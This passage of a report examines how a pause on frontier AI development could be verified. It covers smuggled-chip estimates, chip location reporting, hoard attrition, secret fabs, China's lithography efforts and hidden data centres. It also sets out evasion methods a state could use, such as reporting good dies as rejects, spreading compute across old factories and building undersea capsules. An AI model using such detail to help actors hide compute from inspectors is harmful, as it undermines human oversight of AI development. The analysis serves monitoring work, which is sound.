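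On the Chinese side, Epoch multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sold. It assumed there were 38 to 150 dealers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, most of them selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It also assumed that dealers handled about 82 percent of smuggled chips and that the rest went directly to users. This gave a median estimate of 700,000 H100e.

The final estimate combines the two, which makes its interval narrower than either side's own. It may be too narrow, because Epoch thinks some of the same chips probably appear in both sets of evidence. A cautious monitor could use the full span of the two intervals, 180,000 to 2.3 million. Earlier estimates are in a similar range, but they aren't independent either. In work published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers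 moved 140,000 chips in 2024. ChinaTalk's analyst started from their figure to estimate a total of 452,000 H100e by the end of 2025, and Epoch modelled its dealer calculation on Grunewald and Fist's.

### How investigators noticed

The documented cases are more useful to a monitor than the total because they show what gave the smugglers away. In the largest, US prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company, which sent many of them on to China. According to the indictment, the company lacked the capacity to store or use the servers it was buying. Inspectors could look for the same mismatch by comparing each buyer's purchases with its buildings and power supply. The US Commerce Department had stopped shipments to the company long before the indictment made the allegations public, so the public record can lag well behind what officials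 know.

The second large case closely resembles the chip balance. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at the company's sites, leaving about 50,000 unexplained. The gap doesn't prove smuggling, and under Epoch's model it's possible that none of the chips went to China. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that Megaspeed has a complicated ownership structure and that its owners may have ties to China. A monitor would want to investigate both the missing chips and the owners.

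C4ADS also identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, or half a percent of the value in the Supermicro case. Tracing individual shipments is clearly possible, but in this case it found relatively little.

Journalists found much of the rest by talking to dealers. The Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips and spoke to 11. Dealers could be fairly open because selling these chips is legal inside China. Visits by the manufacturer were a limited obstacle to diversion. One $120 million order was large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia staff, yet Epoch includes its 2,400 chips among the alleged diversions.

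Smuggling is an imperfect guide to cheating on a pause. A government that collected chips for a secret project wouldn't need to advertise them, so monitors would lose one of their best sources of evidence. Epoch notes that journalists have a harder time learning about schemes that a user arranges internally. But the 660,000 H100e may not be hidden from the Chinese government, which could find many of them and declare them under a pause. An amnesty for smuggled chips would make that more likely. The figure measures how badly sellers' records failed to show where chips went, and it shouldn't be treated as a forecast of how many chips would be hidden during a pause.

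Monitors would also have more time than export officials, who have to stop a chip before it crosses the border. A monitor who discovers a diversion a year later can still look for the chip. Epoch points out that detecting smuggling is easier than intercepting it, because catching a repeat offender can reveal earlier deliveries.

### How many chips would escape

Nobody can test how well a full inventory would work before governments try one, but two groups have estimated what it would miss. The MIRI post gives a guess of between 10,000 and 500,000 H100e, assuming that governments fear superintelligence enough to accept intrusive inspections. The missing chips would include some that owners had hidden before the agreement and perhaps some gaming processors that a project had bought and modified. According to the post, though, inspectors would be quite likely to detect the modified processors.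 The post gives no calculation for the range and states that nobody knows the real number.

The AI Futures Project's supplement on covert projects estimates that China could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI-relevant compute at the start of the deal (80 percent interval) without the United States getting unambiguous evidence of a violation, though the United States might still have strong suspicions. The estimate assumes that China begins a competent effort to divert chips one year before the deal and that the United States carries out Plan A's policies competently. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives the median as roughly 0.5 percent and says that the United States could probably hide a similar share, although the team studied that case less closely.

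The supplement's median is 1.5 million H100e, before allowing for the chance that somebody detects the project. If that is 0.5 percent of the total, the total is about 300 million, which fits the scenario's figures for 2029. The interval of 0.1 to 1.4 percent then corresponds to 300,000 to 4.2 million H100e. The scenario's secret project, with 500,000 H100e, would have less than 0.2 percent of the total.

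Astral Codex Ten gives a different figure, saying that the deal's monitors could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, mostly in huge data centres and the rest through customer records. If the other 1.5 percent is a share of the world's chips, it comes to 4.5 million H100e. That is three times the supplement's median and slightly above the top of its interval, so monitors could expect to find 98.5 percent in a bad case. But the article also applies the figure to China's chips alone. If China had 14 percent of the world's compute, as ChinaTalk's estimate suggests, 1.5 percent of its chips would be about 0.2 percent of the world's, or roughly 600,000 H100e. The supplement's interval is a better guide because the supplement states what its percentages refer to.

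| Estimate | What it covers | H100e | Share of world stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Chips that escape monitoring under the draft treaty | 10,000 to 500,000 | 0.05 to 2.5 percent of 20 million |
| AI Futures Project | Chips China could divert before a deal in 2029 | 300,000 to 4.2 million | 0.1 to 1.4 percent of 300 million |
| Epoch AI | Chips that smugglers brought to China by the end of 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million | 1.5 to 8 percent of 20 million |

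The first two estimates are similar as shares of the chip stock, if MIRI's guess refers to a stock of about 20 million. Their absolute numbers differ mostly because the stock is not the same size when counting begins. If monitors missed 0.5 percent of the chips, they would miss 100,000 H100e today and 1.5 million in the scenario's 2029. This is a good reason to start a register of chips now, even if a pause is years away.

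Epoch's central estimate of 3 percent is about twice the top of the AI Futures Project's interval. The interval could still be right, because smugglers had several years and faced weaker controls than Plan A proposes. Chips already smuggled would also become a smaller share of the stock as it grows. The 660,000 H100e would be only about 0.2 percent of the stock in 2029, although the absolute number would still matter under a halt. But sellers' records have so far been less reliable than the optimistic estimates require, so those estimates depend heavily on better enforcement before the deal and cooperation from the buyers' governments afterwards.

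### Chips that report their location

Inspectors could update the register more cheaply if they could check chips' locations remotely. In one method, each chip holds a secret cryptographic key. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key and returns it, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer.

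Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, suggest that the US Commerce Department could require owners outside the United States to prove periodically that their chips are not in China, as a condition of importing them. The results would show the scale of smuggling, which chips had disappeared and which exporters had sold them. Under a pause, inspectors could use the same data to replace much of their routine counting without visiting every site, and owners could give just the general location of each chip.

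The method has to protect the key, because anyone who extracted it could make another device respond in the chip's place. The method would also produce false alarms. If repairs or network faults kept half a percent of 20 million chips from responding in a given week, inspectors would have 100,000 chips to account for. They would have to focus on chips that had been unresponsive for months, or on owners with unusually many unresponsive chips.

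Location reporting would do little to help inspectors find chips that are already hidden. Older chips may lack a secure way to report, and a hoarder is unlikely to add one. Even a properly equipped chip can report only when it is connected to a network. If a chip doesn't report, inspectors know they have lost track of it, but not where it went or whether it still works. Location reporting would mainly help stop further losses from the declared stock, which would also let inspectors spend more time on the chips that were missing from the beginning.

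### How failures shrink a hoard

If a fraction *d* of a hidden stock fails each year and nobody replaces the losses, the number of chips left after *y* years is:

$$N_y = N_0 (1 - d)^y$$

In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, a participant guessed that AI processors mostly break after about five years of use, which would badly hurt a secret project that couldn't buy more. If "mostly" means at least half, *d* is at least 13 percent. The guess is unsupported, but MIRI knows of no good estimate to replace it.

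The table shows what different failure rates would do to a hoard of 500,000 H100e, the top of MIRI's range.

| Chips that fail each year | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years | Years until 40,000 are left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 387,000 | 299,000 | 49 |
| 10 percent | 295,000 | 174,000 | 24 |
| 13 percent | 249,000 | 124,000 | 18 |
| 20 percent | 164,000 | 54,000 | 11 |

Even at the highest of these rates, a large hoard would take more than a decade to fall to 40,000 H100e, and better algorithms could make the remaining chips more dangerous in the meantime. Failures would help more against a small hoard already close to the limit. The failure rate probably wouldn't be constant, because chips in storage should last longer than chips under heavy load, and a project might repair a server whose power supply or cooling had failed.

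A pause would soon produce much better data on chip failures. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would certify the destruction of broken chips in declared data centres, so they could record how often each model fails at each age. This record would help them estimate how fast a hidden stock was shrinking and test owners' claims about chips lost before the agreement. Suppose an owner of a million chips said that 10 percent had failed in a year, but similar chips elsewhere failed at 8 percent a year. The difference would be 20,000 chips, and chance alone would explain only a few hundred. Poor cooling or harder use might explain the rest, but inspectors would have good reason to ask to see the broken chips.

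## Watching for a secret chip factory

Hidden chips wear out, so a secret project that expects to last for many years needs a supply of new ones. A hidden fab could provide them. It would also make the chip inventory less accurate every year, because the number of missing chips would keep growing. Scher and colleagues describe the supply chain for AI chips as "relatively easy to monitor and hard to clandestinely replicate". China has been trying to replicate it since about 2019, partly in secret, and its results are the best evidence of how hard it is to do so secretly.

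### The production chain

An AI chip goes through seven main steps before a server maker can use it.

| Step | What happens | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Engineers lay out the circuits in specialised software | Nvidia designs most AI chips, but many firms have the skill |
| Masks | A mask shop writes each layer of the design onto a plate, with dozens of plates per chip | Large fabs and some specialist firms |
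| Lithography | A machine projects each mask's pattern onto a silicon wafer coated with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical | Only ASML for EUV; ASML dominates older types too |
| Etching and deposition | Other machines cut the pattern into the wafer and add thin films of new material | Several firms, including Chinese ones |
| Memory | Separate fabs make memory dies and stack them into HBM | Two or three firms dominate |
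| Packaging | A plant mounts the processor and its HBM on a shared base | A few firms, led by TSMC |
| Testing | Machines check each die and reject the failures | Many firms |

The fab repeats lithography, etching and deposition for every layer, so a wafer takes about three months to finish. Chipmakers name each process generation after a length in nanometres. In Tom's Hardware's *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing*, the lithography specialist Chris Mack says these names "almost have no meaning", although a smaller number usually means denser circuits. Most AI chips are made with versions of TSMC's five-nanometre process, which Scher and colleagues think only two or three plants can run.

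A thief can copy a chip design as a file, but engineers fit each design to one fab's process, and adapting it to another takes a lot of rework. EUV lithography is much harder to copy. ASML's machines cost around $250 million and the most advanced weigh 180 tons, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). They make their light by firing lasers at molten tin 50,000 times a second, and focus it with mirrors that the German firm Carl Zeiss takes months to produce.

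### How many wafers a secret project needs

Advanced fabs use round wafers 300 mm across. The number of whole dies that fit on one is approximately:

$$n = \frac{\pi D^2}{4A} - \frac{\pi D}{\sqrt{2A}}$$

*D* is the wafer's diameter and *A* is the area of one die. The first term is the wafer's area divided by the die's, and the second subtracts the dies that the edge cuts off. The H100's processor has an area of 814 mm², which gives about 63 dies. The gaps between dies take up space, so 60 is a reasonable working figure.

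Some of those dies will have defects. TSMC doesn't publish its yield, the share of dies that work, but suppose it is 60 percent. Each wafer then provides 36 good processors, so making 100,000 H100s takes about 2,800 wafers. A fab that starts 50,000 wafers a month, which is large but not exceptional, goes through that many in less than two days.

Without EUV, a fab has to use deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, whose light has a wavelength of 193 nm instead of EUV's 13.5 nm. The best DUV machines are immersion models, which print smaller patterns by keeping water between the lens and the wafer. To get finer circuits than one exposure allows, the fab splits a layer of the chip into several simpler patterns and prints them one after another. Each extra exposure has to line up with everything beneath it, which adds to the chances of a defect. Mack says three DUV exposures cost about the same as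 one EUV exposure, and EUV is cheaper once a layer needs four DUV exposures.

Huawei's Ascend 910B shows roughly what a chip from an older process can do. By ChinaTalk's figures, each one is equivalent to about a third of an H100, so matching 100,000 H100s takes about 300,000 of them. The table uses the H100's die size and several possible yields for the older process.

| Process | Yield | Wafers for 100,000 H100e | Wafers for 40,000 H100e |
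|---|---|---|---|
| With EUV | 60 percent | 2,800 | 1,100 |
| DUV only | 60 percent | 8,300 | 3,300 |
| DUV only | 30 percent | 17,000 | 6,700 |
| DUV only | 10 percent | 50,000 | 20,000 |

Even 50,000 wafers a year is less than a tenth of the large fab's output. The project wouldn't need many lithography machines either. If each wafer needs 60 passes through an immersion machine that handles 100 wafers an hour for 6,000 hours a year, one machine could finish 10,000 wafers a year. Two machines would be enough at a yield of 30 percent, and five at 10 percent.

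The main obstacles to building a secret fab are getting a complete set of equipment, the right materials and people who can make it all work. Even a small fab needs at least one of every kind of machine. Cost is much less of an obstacle. Mack doubts that a three-nanometre or two-nanometre process would be economically viable without EUV, but a government that wants 100,000 H100e for a secret project can accept costs that would bankrupt a company. However, using 300,000 weaker chips instead of 100,000 H100s would require a larger site and more electricity, making the data centre harder to hide.

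### How long a new fab takes

*No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined how long companies took to build 635 new fabs from 1990 to 2020. TrendForce, a market research firm, lists the average times from ground-breaking to production.

| Place | Days | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 584 | 19 |
| South Korea | 620 | 20 |
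| Taiwan | 654 | 21 |
| World | 682 | 22 |
| Europe and the Middle East | 690 | 23 |
| China | 701 | 23 |
| United States | 736 | 24 |
| Southeast Asia | 781 | 26 |

Construction times changed over the period these averages cover. In the 2010s, fabs took an average of 675 days to build in China and 918 in the United States, according to Chinascope. In Semiconductor Digest, the construction company Exyte estimates about 20 months for a very large fab in Taiwan and 38 months for one in the United States, though its US figure starts from permits and design. A secret fab could skip the public permits, but disguising the building or putting it underground would probably take longer than the permits do.

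These times include installing the equipment, if it arrives by the time the building is ready. An ordinary company orders its machines well in advance, but a secret buyer working through middlemen could easily lose a year. The fab then has to raise its yield. The first wafers usually contain few working dies, and engineers have to find out why and adjust the process. Because a wafer takes three months to finish, they can complete only a few rounds a year, although they can test individual steps faster. One to two years is a reasonable allowance for raising the yield if the team already knows the process.

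A country that can't import lithography machines has to develop them first. ASML built its first working EUV prototype in 2001, and chips made with its EUV machines first went on sale in 2019. China's programme began in about 2019, and people close to it told Reuters that 2030 was a realistic date for working chips. That gives a range of about 11 years for China to 18 for ASML, and ASML's figure leaves out its work before the prototype.

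| Stage | Imported tools | Own EUV tools |
|---|---|---|
| Developing the lithography | None | 11 to 18 years |
| Building and equipping the fab | 2 to 3 years | At the same time |
| Raising the yield | 1 to 2 years | 1 to 2 years |
| Total | 3 to 5 years | 12 to 20 years |

These totals are rough, but they differ greatly depending on whether the project can get foreign machines. A country that makes its own DUV machines would fall between the two columns.

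The quickest way to make AI chips secretly is to use an existing fab. One that makes phone processors when a pause begins already has most of what it needs to make AI processors, and could switch part of a line to them with a new set of masks. The MIRI draft therefore covers fabs that could make AI chips as well as those that already do. It also requires inspectors to oversee the closure or conversion of any monitored fab, so that its equipment doesn't disappear.

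### Signs of a hidden fab

Semiconductor Digest describes commercial fabs that have 40,000 square metres of cleanroom and 2,000 machines, and that take 30 to 40 million hours of work to build. That is a year's work for 15,000 to 20,000 people. A secret fab could be far smaller, and satellite analysts might mistake it for an ordinary factory or warehouse. The supplies going into it would reveal more than its size.

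Lithography machines are the most useful supplies to track because there are so few of them. ASML sells about 130 a year of the kind Chinese firms are trying to replace, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026). Ten years of sales at that rate would come to 1,300 machines, so inspectors could visit every one, which they could never do with millions of chips. The machines also need spare parts and regular visits from the manufacturer's engineers. If a customer stops asking for service, or orders parts for a machine it isn't supposed to have, inspectors have a reason to visit.

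The MIRI draft would normally allow members to sell each other chips, but it would require the consensus of the executive council for any transfer of machines for making AI chips. Scher and colleagues explain that AI chips typically last only a few years, while a factory can keep producing them for many more. They worry especially about a country that joins, builds up its own supply chain and then leaves.

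A register of machines would have to include old and broken ones. Reuters' sources say China is salvaging parts from older ASML machines and buying others second-hand, sometimes through chains of companies that hide the final buyer. Banks regularly auction used chipmaking equipment, and Reuters found listings for auctions of older ASML machines in China as recently as October 2025. The first owner's records may therefore be honest but no longer show where a machine is.

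Materials leave a longer record of purchases than machines, because a fab has to keep buying them. McKinsey estimates that wafers, photoresist, specialist gases and other materials account for about 25 percent of the cost of making chips over a fab's lifetime. CSET points out that many of these materials have a limited shelf life, so a secret fab couldn't rely on a ten-year stockpile bought before the pause. If photoresist suppliers had to report their customers, a delivery to an unknown plant would stand out.

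Tracking purchases of materials works much less well if the state also has legal fabs. A secret line processing 17,000 wafers a year would use about 3 percent as much material as a legal fab processing 600,000. Managers at the legal fab could order a little extra and pass it on, and the difference might look like ordinary waste. Inspectors would have to compare purchases with output at every legal fab, and even then they might not notice a 3 percent discrepancy.

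Water and electricity use can help show whether a suspicious building is a fab. Fabs rinse wafers in ultrapure water many times, so they need a purification plant and a way to treat water contaminated with acids and other chemicals. They also have to keep the cleanroom's air filtered and at a constant temperature day and night, which makes their power demand unusually steady. A data centre's demand can be steady too, but data centres don't use etching gas, so deliveries of it would suggest a fab.

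Company records and job advertisements can expose a firm that tries to stay hidden. Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned maker of lithography machines, has no website and has published nothing about its operations. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* cites public records showing that it has two state-owned shareholders and 7 billion yuan of registered capital. Corporate and recruitment records also show that it shares an address with Yuliangsheng, a start-up that had been testing a DUV machine. But the records became useful only after a source had identified the company. Without such a tip, a monitor would have to search thousands of new firms for unexplained capital and unusual combinations of skills.

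### Checks at declared fabs

Inspectors at a declared fab must ensure that every AI processor it makes goes into the register. The closest arms control precedent is the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles. For thirteen years, inspectors could watch the perimeter and gates of former missile factories, weigh any vehicle large enough to carry a missile and sometimes x-ray it, but they didn't go inside the factories.

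Inspectors would have to follow wafers inside the fab, because chips are too easy to hide for checks at the gates to be enough. A wafer is less than a millimetre thick, and 100,000 bare H100 dies would take up about 63 litres, the volume of a large rucksack. Manufacturers already mark each wafer with a code and track its movements with software. Inspectors could compare those records with the number of blank wafers the fab bought, and place cameras where wafers enter the line, go for testing and leave. The IAEA monitors nuclear plants in a similar way, using more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals, according to Scher and colleagues.

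The easiest way to hide a diversion is to report good chips as rejects. Suppose a fab processes 27,800 wafers a year at a true yield of 60 percent, producing a million good processors. If its managers report a yield of 55 percent, they can keep three good dies from every wafer, or about 83,000 a year. That is about twice the 40,000 H100e that could match the yardstick run in a year, and a five-point change in yield wouldn't surprise anybody in the industry. Many dies that fail a test can also work with their faulty sections switched off.

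Inspectors would have to keep all rejected dies under seal, retest a random sample and watch the rest being crushed, because a factory could report a plausible yield and still divert working chips. They would also need the original test results, since a manager could set the pass mark too high so that working dies fail. The same controls would have to cover packaging plants, where workers discard some finished processors together with their memory.

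A fab could also make AI processors on a line it has declared for something else. Scher and colleagues say that it is hard to tell what a chip does from its outside, but that AI chips are easy to identify by their large amounts of high-bandwidth memory and their circuits for multiplying matrices. Inspectors can also look at die size, because a wafer holds hundreds of phone processors but only about 60 H100s. A cheat could avoid this check by dividing a processor into several small dies and joining them later, so inspectors should also check the masks and examine sample dies under a microscope. Fab owners would resist, since their process is their most valuable secret. Inspectors could ease this concern by counting wafers and checking finished dies without seeing the machines' settings.

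The MIRI draft would halt production of AI chips where inspectors can't track the output. It would also let the executive council cap total annual production, so that no country could build up a large stock and then withdraw. Scher and colleagues consider a complete ban as a fallback but reject it for now because of the benefits of new chips. Under a ban, inspectors wouldn't need to account for rejects and yields, but they would still have to check that fabs were making only other kinds of chip.

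*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists chip supply chain tracking among the measures that governments need to start early. Scher and Thiergart also expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to help verify what a fab produces. These would be particularly useful for checking yields, because dozens of engineers at a fab know the real figure.

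### China's attempt to copy the chain

China can already make AI chips without EUV. In 2023, analysts took apart a Huawei phone and found a processor that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC had made with a seven-nanometre process on DUV machines. A later Huawei processor came closer to five-nanometre density, but Tom's Hardware reports that it was still well short of TSMC's and Samsung's established processes.

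China's capacity to make AI chips alone is harder to estimate. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies have supplied 904,000 H100e (90 percent range: 560,000 to 1.1 million). Most of this is from Huawei, which supplied about 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 Ascend 910Cs. Each 910C contains two dies, so these chips needed about 1.9 million dies. Huawei had illicitly bought more than that from TSMC, so the total is weak evidence of what China's own fabs can produce, although SMIC also makes Ascend dies.

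That may change within a few years. Morgan Stanley expects China to meet 70 percent of its own demand for AI chips by 2030, up from 42 percent in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Memory is one of the remaining gaps. The bank estimates that CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, gets only a third as many bits from each wafer as its Western competitors, and that its older process explains only about a third of the shortfall. But the bank thinks CXMT can make the memory for HBM3e, a recent generation of HBM, without EUV. Micron has already made competitive memory without EUV.

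Lithography is further behind. Aishengna planned to make about five immersion machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, and they still needed testing. *Huawei orchestrates China's DUV lithography push to cut reliance on ASML* (Li, 2026) describes Huawei as the organiser of this effort, connecting equipment suppliers with chipmakers such as SMIC. Five machines are commercially trivial next to ASML's 130, but on the estimate above they could process enough wafers for 100,000 H100e a year even at a yield of 10 percent. China also has many imported machines. Reuters reports that China accounted for about 16 percent of ASML's sales in the first half of 2026, and that Chinese chipmakers were still buying many DUV machines.

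The EUV project is a more direct test of secrecy. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team including former ASML engineers had finished a prototype in a guarded Shenzhen laboratory early that year. Some recruits worked under false names, and Huawei, which coordinates the wider effort, kept its teams apart. The machine filled nearly a whole factory floor and produced EUV light, but it had made no working chips, which the government wanted by 2028. The main weakness was the optics, because the team couldn't get mirrors like the ones Zeiss makes.

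Officials and companies have since been more open. In October 2026, Richard Yu, the head of Huawei's consumer business, confirmed that China was developing its own EUV lithography, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). The same month, the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed a 15-watt EUV light source and claimed that 90 percent of its components were Chinese. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) puts mass production three to five years away.

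There are good reasons to be sceptical. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* points out that the company exhibited the device without switching it on, and probably measured the power at the source, before the losses on the way to the wafer. In 2007, ASML's early demonstration machines had about 10 watts left after some of those losses, and chips made with its EUV machines didn't go on sale until twelve years later. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that experts doubt China can develop a viable machine within the next decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suspects that the announcements are partly meant to persuade the United States that its export controls are pointless.

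The experts are mostly judging whether the machines could compete commercially, but a secret project could manage with much less. Suppose each of the 2,800 wafers for 100,000 H100s needs 15 EUV exposures. A machine that exposed only 10 wafers an hour would be useless to TSMC, but it could finish all 42,000 exposures in 4,200 hours, or about six months. The light source could be weak as long as the optics were precise and the machine was reliable. China has not yet demonstrated either the optics or the reliability, so a monitor should pay more attention to news about mirrors and alignment than to announcements about the light source's power.

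The Shenzhen project undermines part of the claim that nobody could copy the supply chain in secret. Thousands of engineers were involved in the effort, which ran for about six years before the public learned of the prototype, although intelligence agencies may have known sooner. But the team depended on former ASML staff and salvaged foreign parts. Reuters also described the machine at least two years before anyone expected it to make a chip, which would be enough warning for a monitor who could act on it.

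The claim is weaker for DUV, because China already has the machines, the engineers and fabs where it could hide a small production line. As Chinese firms replace foreign suppliers, those suppliers' records will also cover less of the supply chain. By the early 2030s, monitors might learn very little about China's chip production from ASML, TSMC and the Korean memory makers, and might depend almost entirely on access to the Chinese fabs.

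## Spotting an underground or disguised data centre while it is being built

Once a secret project has chips, it still needs somewhere to power and cool them. Builders have to do much of the construction outdoors and before any forbidden training begins, so a monitor who recognises it has some time to act. How much time depends on the site. A company can fill an old factory with 100,000 chips in a few months, while digging halls of the same capacity out of a mountain would probably take years.

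### How long each kind of site takes

The best-known example of fast construction is Colossus, a data centre with 100,000 H100s that Elon Musk's company xAI set up in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024. At the start of September, Musk announced that the job had taken 122 days (Fortune, 2024). That implies a start in early May, but Fortune reports that xAI chose the site only in June. *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, from the newsletter measuredai, reports that Colossus started up in July. The head of Supermicro, which supplied servers, confirmed the 122 days, and Kennedy repeated the figure in *Inside the 100K GPU xAI Colossus Cluster* after a tour that Supermicro sponsored. Nobody independent seems to have checked it, but all these accounts indicate that the job took months.

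xAI could move so fast because it took over an empty Electrolux appliance factory. According to Introl's *xAI's Memphis Colossus*, builders had quoted Musk 18 to 24 months for a new data centre. Electricity set the pace. The factory came with a 15-megawatt (MW) supply, whereas 100,000 H100s need about 150 MW, by the estimate of Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*. xAI made up much of the difference with gas turbines. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal charity, photographed the site from the air and counted 35 of them, although xAI had applied for a permit for only 15.

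An ordinary new campus takes longer. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* cites an estimate of about 15 months for large clusters that Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI built, compared with six months for the first 200 MW of xAI's second Memphis site. The timeline is similar for a 222 MW data centre in Texas that the cloud company TensorWave is renting. The landlord expects to start handing it over in the second half of 2027, about 11 to 16 months after TensorWave's law firm announced the deal (Foley, 2026). The grid connection usually determines the schedule. In 2025 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a large power transformer at 128 weeks, so developers have to order one long before they break ground.

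There is no documented case of anyone excavating a large underground site for AI training, so the time has to come from a calculation. A rack of 64 H100s and its share of the aisles take up about 3 square metres, which makes about 5,000 square metres for 100,000 chips. Suppose power equipment, pumps, network switches and corridors take up another 15,000, and the halls are 6 metres high:

$$V = 20{,}000 \text{ m}^2 \times 6 \text{ m} = 120{,}000 \text{ m}^3$$

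Gulf News' *Dubai Metro Blue Line* describes a tunnel boring machine 9.6 metres across that advances 13 to 17 metres a day. It removes roughly 950 to 1,200 cubic metres of ground daily, so it would take 100 to 130 days to excavate this volume. A crew using explosives on a single 60-square-metre rock face, advancing 4 metres a day, would need 500 days. The crew also has to build an entrance, support the rock and keep water out before electricians can start. If that takes a year and fitting out the halls takes another, the whole job would take two to four years.

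| Site | Case | Time | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converted factory | Colossus, 100,000 H100s | About 4 months | Power supply |
| Converted industrial site | xAI's second Memphis site, first 200 MW | 6 months | Power supply |
| New campus | Clusters that Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI built | About 15 months | Grid connection and transformers |
| New underground halls | Calculation for 100,000 H100e | 2 to 4 years | Digging and lining |

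A disused mine or a finished tunnel would save most of the digging, and might bring the last figure down to about a year.

### What construction shows

| | Industrial building | Mine or tunnel | Seabed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main signs | New substation, generators, cooling units | Excavated rock, access roads, ventilation shafts, substation | Pressure vessels, cable ships, crane barges |
| Best time to look | When heavy equipment arrives | During the digging | While yards build the capsules and ships lay the cable |
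| Innocent explanations | Factories, cold stores, legal data centres | Mining, railways, military shelters | Wind farms, telecoms cables |
| Repairs once it runs | Easy | Fairly easy | Very hard |

A data centre disguised as an ordinary industrial building has the fewest visible signs, because lorries and workers come and go at any factory and the computers arrive in crates. The equipment outside is easier to spot. Epoch AI's *STACK Infrastructure NVA02* (2026) estimates that one data centre in Virginia has 85 MW of power for its computers and computing capacity equivalent to about 61,000 H100 chips. The estimate draws on satellite images, a model that infers power from the cooling equipment, and company disclosures. Epoch AI doesn't know who owns the chips. An analyst with a reason to look at a particular building can therefore estimate the size of an undeclared site from above without knowing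 whose it is.

The images also have to be recent. When Epoch AI updated its entry on 16 June 2026, its latest high-resolution image was from 13 February, 123 days earlier. If Musk's figure of 122 days is right, xAI's whole conversion would have fitted into that gap. Governments have better satellites than a research institute, but they can't study every warehouse in a large country every month.

Monitors would find even less evidence at a smaller site. At 1.5 kilowatts per H100e, the 15 MW supply that came with the Electrolux factory could power 10,000 H100e without any new power line or turbine. Four such buildings, linked for distributed training, could match the yardstick run in about a year. The only visible change at each might be extra cooling units. Satellite searches for new substations would therefore work much better against a single site of 100,000 H100e than against the same number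 spread across ten old factories.

Tunnelling produces waste that is hard to overlook. The contractors building HS2, a British railway, dug out 1.2 million cubic metres of material for one pair of tunnels. Removing it by road would have taken around 100,000 truck movements, according to BDC Magazine's *HS2's reveals first completed 'green' tunnel* (2026). At that ratio, removing the 120,000 cubic metres in the calculation above would take 10,000 movements, or 27 a day for a year. Broken rock takes up perhaps half as much space again as solid rock, so this waste, piled 10 metres high, would cover 18,000 square metres, about two and a half football pitches.

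HS2's contractors avoided those journeys by using the earth on site to cover an 880-metre tunnel they had built in an open cutting. The tunnel is up to 16 metres wide, so it has nearly 14,000 square metres of floor, about two thirds of what the hypothetical data centre needs. Once the plants grow, it will look much like a low hill. But the work began in early 2021 and was visible from above for years, so anyone with old satellite images could tell what was underneath. Monitors should keep such images even for sites that don't look suspicious at the time.

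Cooling also limits where an underground site can go. Removing 150 MW of heat with air alone, warmed by 20 °C, would require fans to move about 6,200 cubic metres a second. At 10 metres a second, the shafts would need a combined opening of about 620 square metres, more than eight times the cross-section of the Dubai tunnel. Water carries far more heat per cubic metre, so a flow of 3.6 cubic metres a second, warmed by 10 °C, would remove the same heat through a pipe about 1.5 metres wide. A large buried data centre would therefore probably need a river, a lake, the sea or cooling towers, and monitors could look for crews digging pipe trenches between a tunnel and water.

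### Under the sea

Nobody has yet trained a frontier model under water. Microsoft's Project Natick kept 864 servers in a steel capsule off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, but they drew only 240 kilowatts and included none of the AI chips used for frontier training. The Chinese company Highlander runs a commercial site off Hainan with about 800 servers, and another off Shanghai that is only partly under water. Teague and colleagues examine whether a state could build an underwater site large enough for a training run on the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips, which would draw 150 to 200 megawatts.

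One analysis finds no serious obstacle to powering or cooling a data centre on the seabed. Undersea cables already carry a gigawatt or more, and seawater is an excellent coolant. At 2 MW per capsule, the cluster would need 75 to 100 capsules spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares of seabed. This assumes capsules much bigger than those in Microsoft's Project Natick. It would take 625 Natick capsules to use 150 MW.

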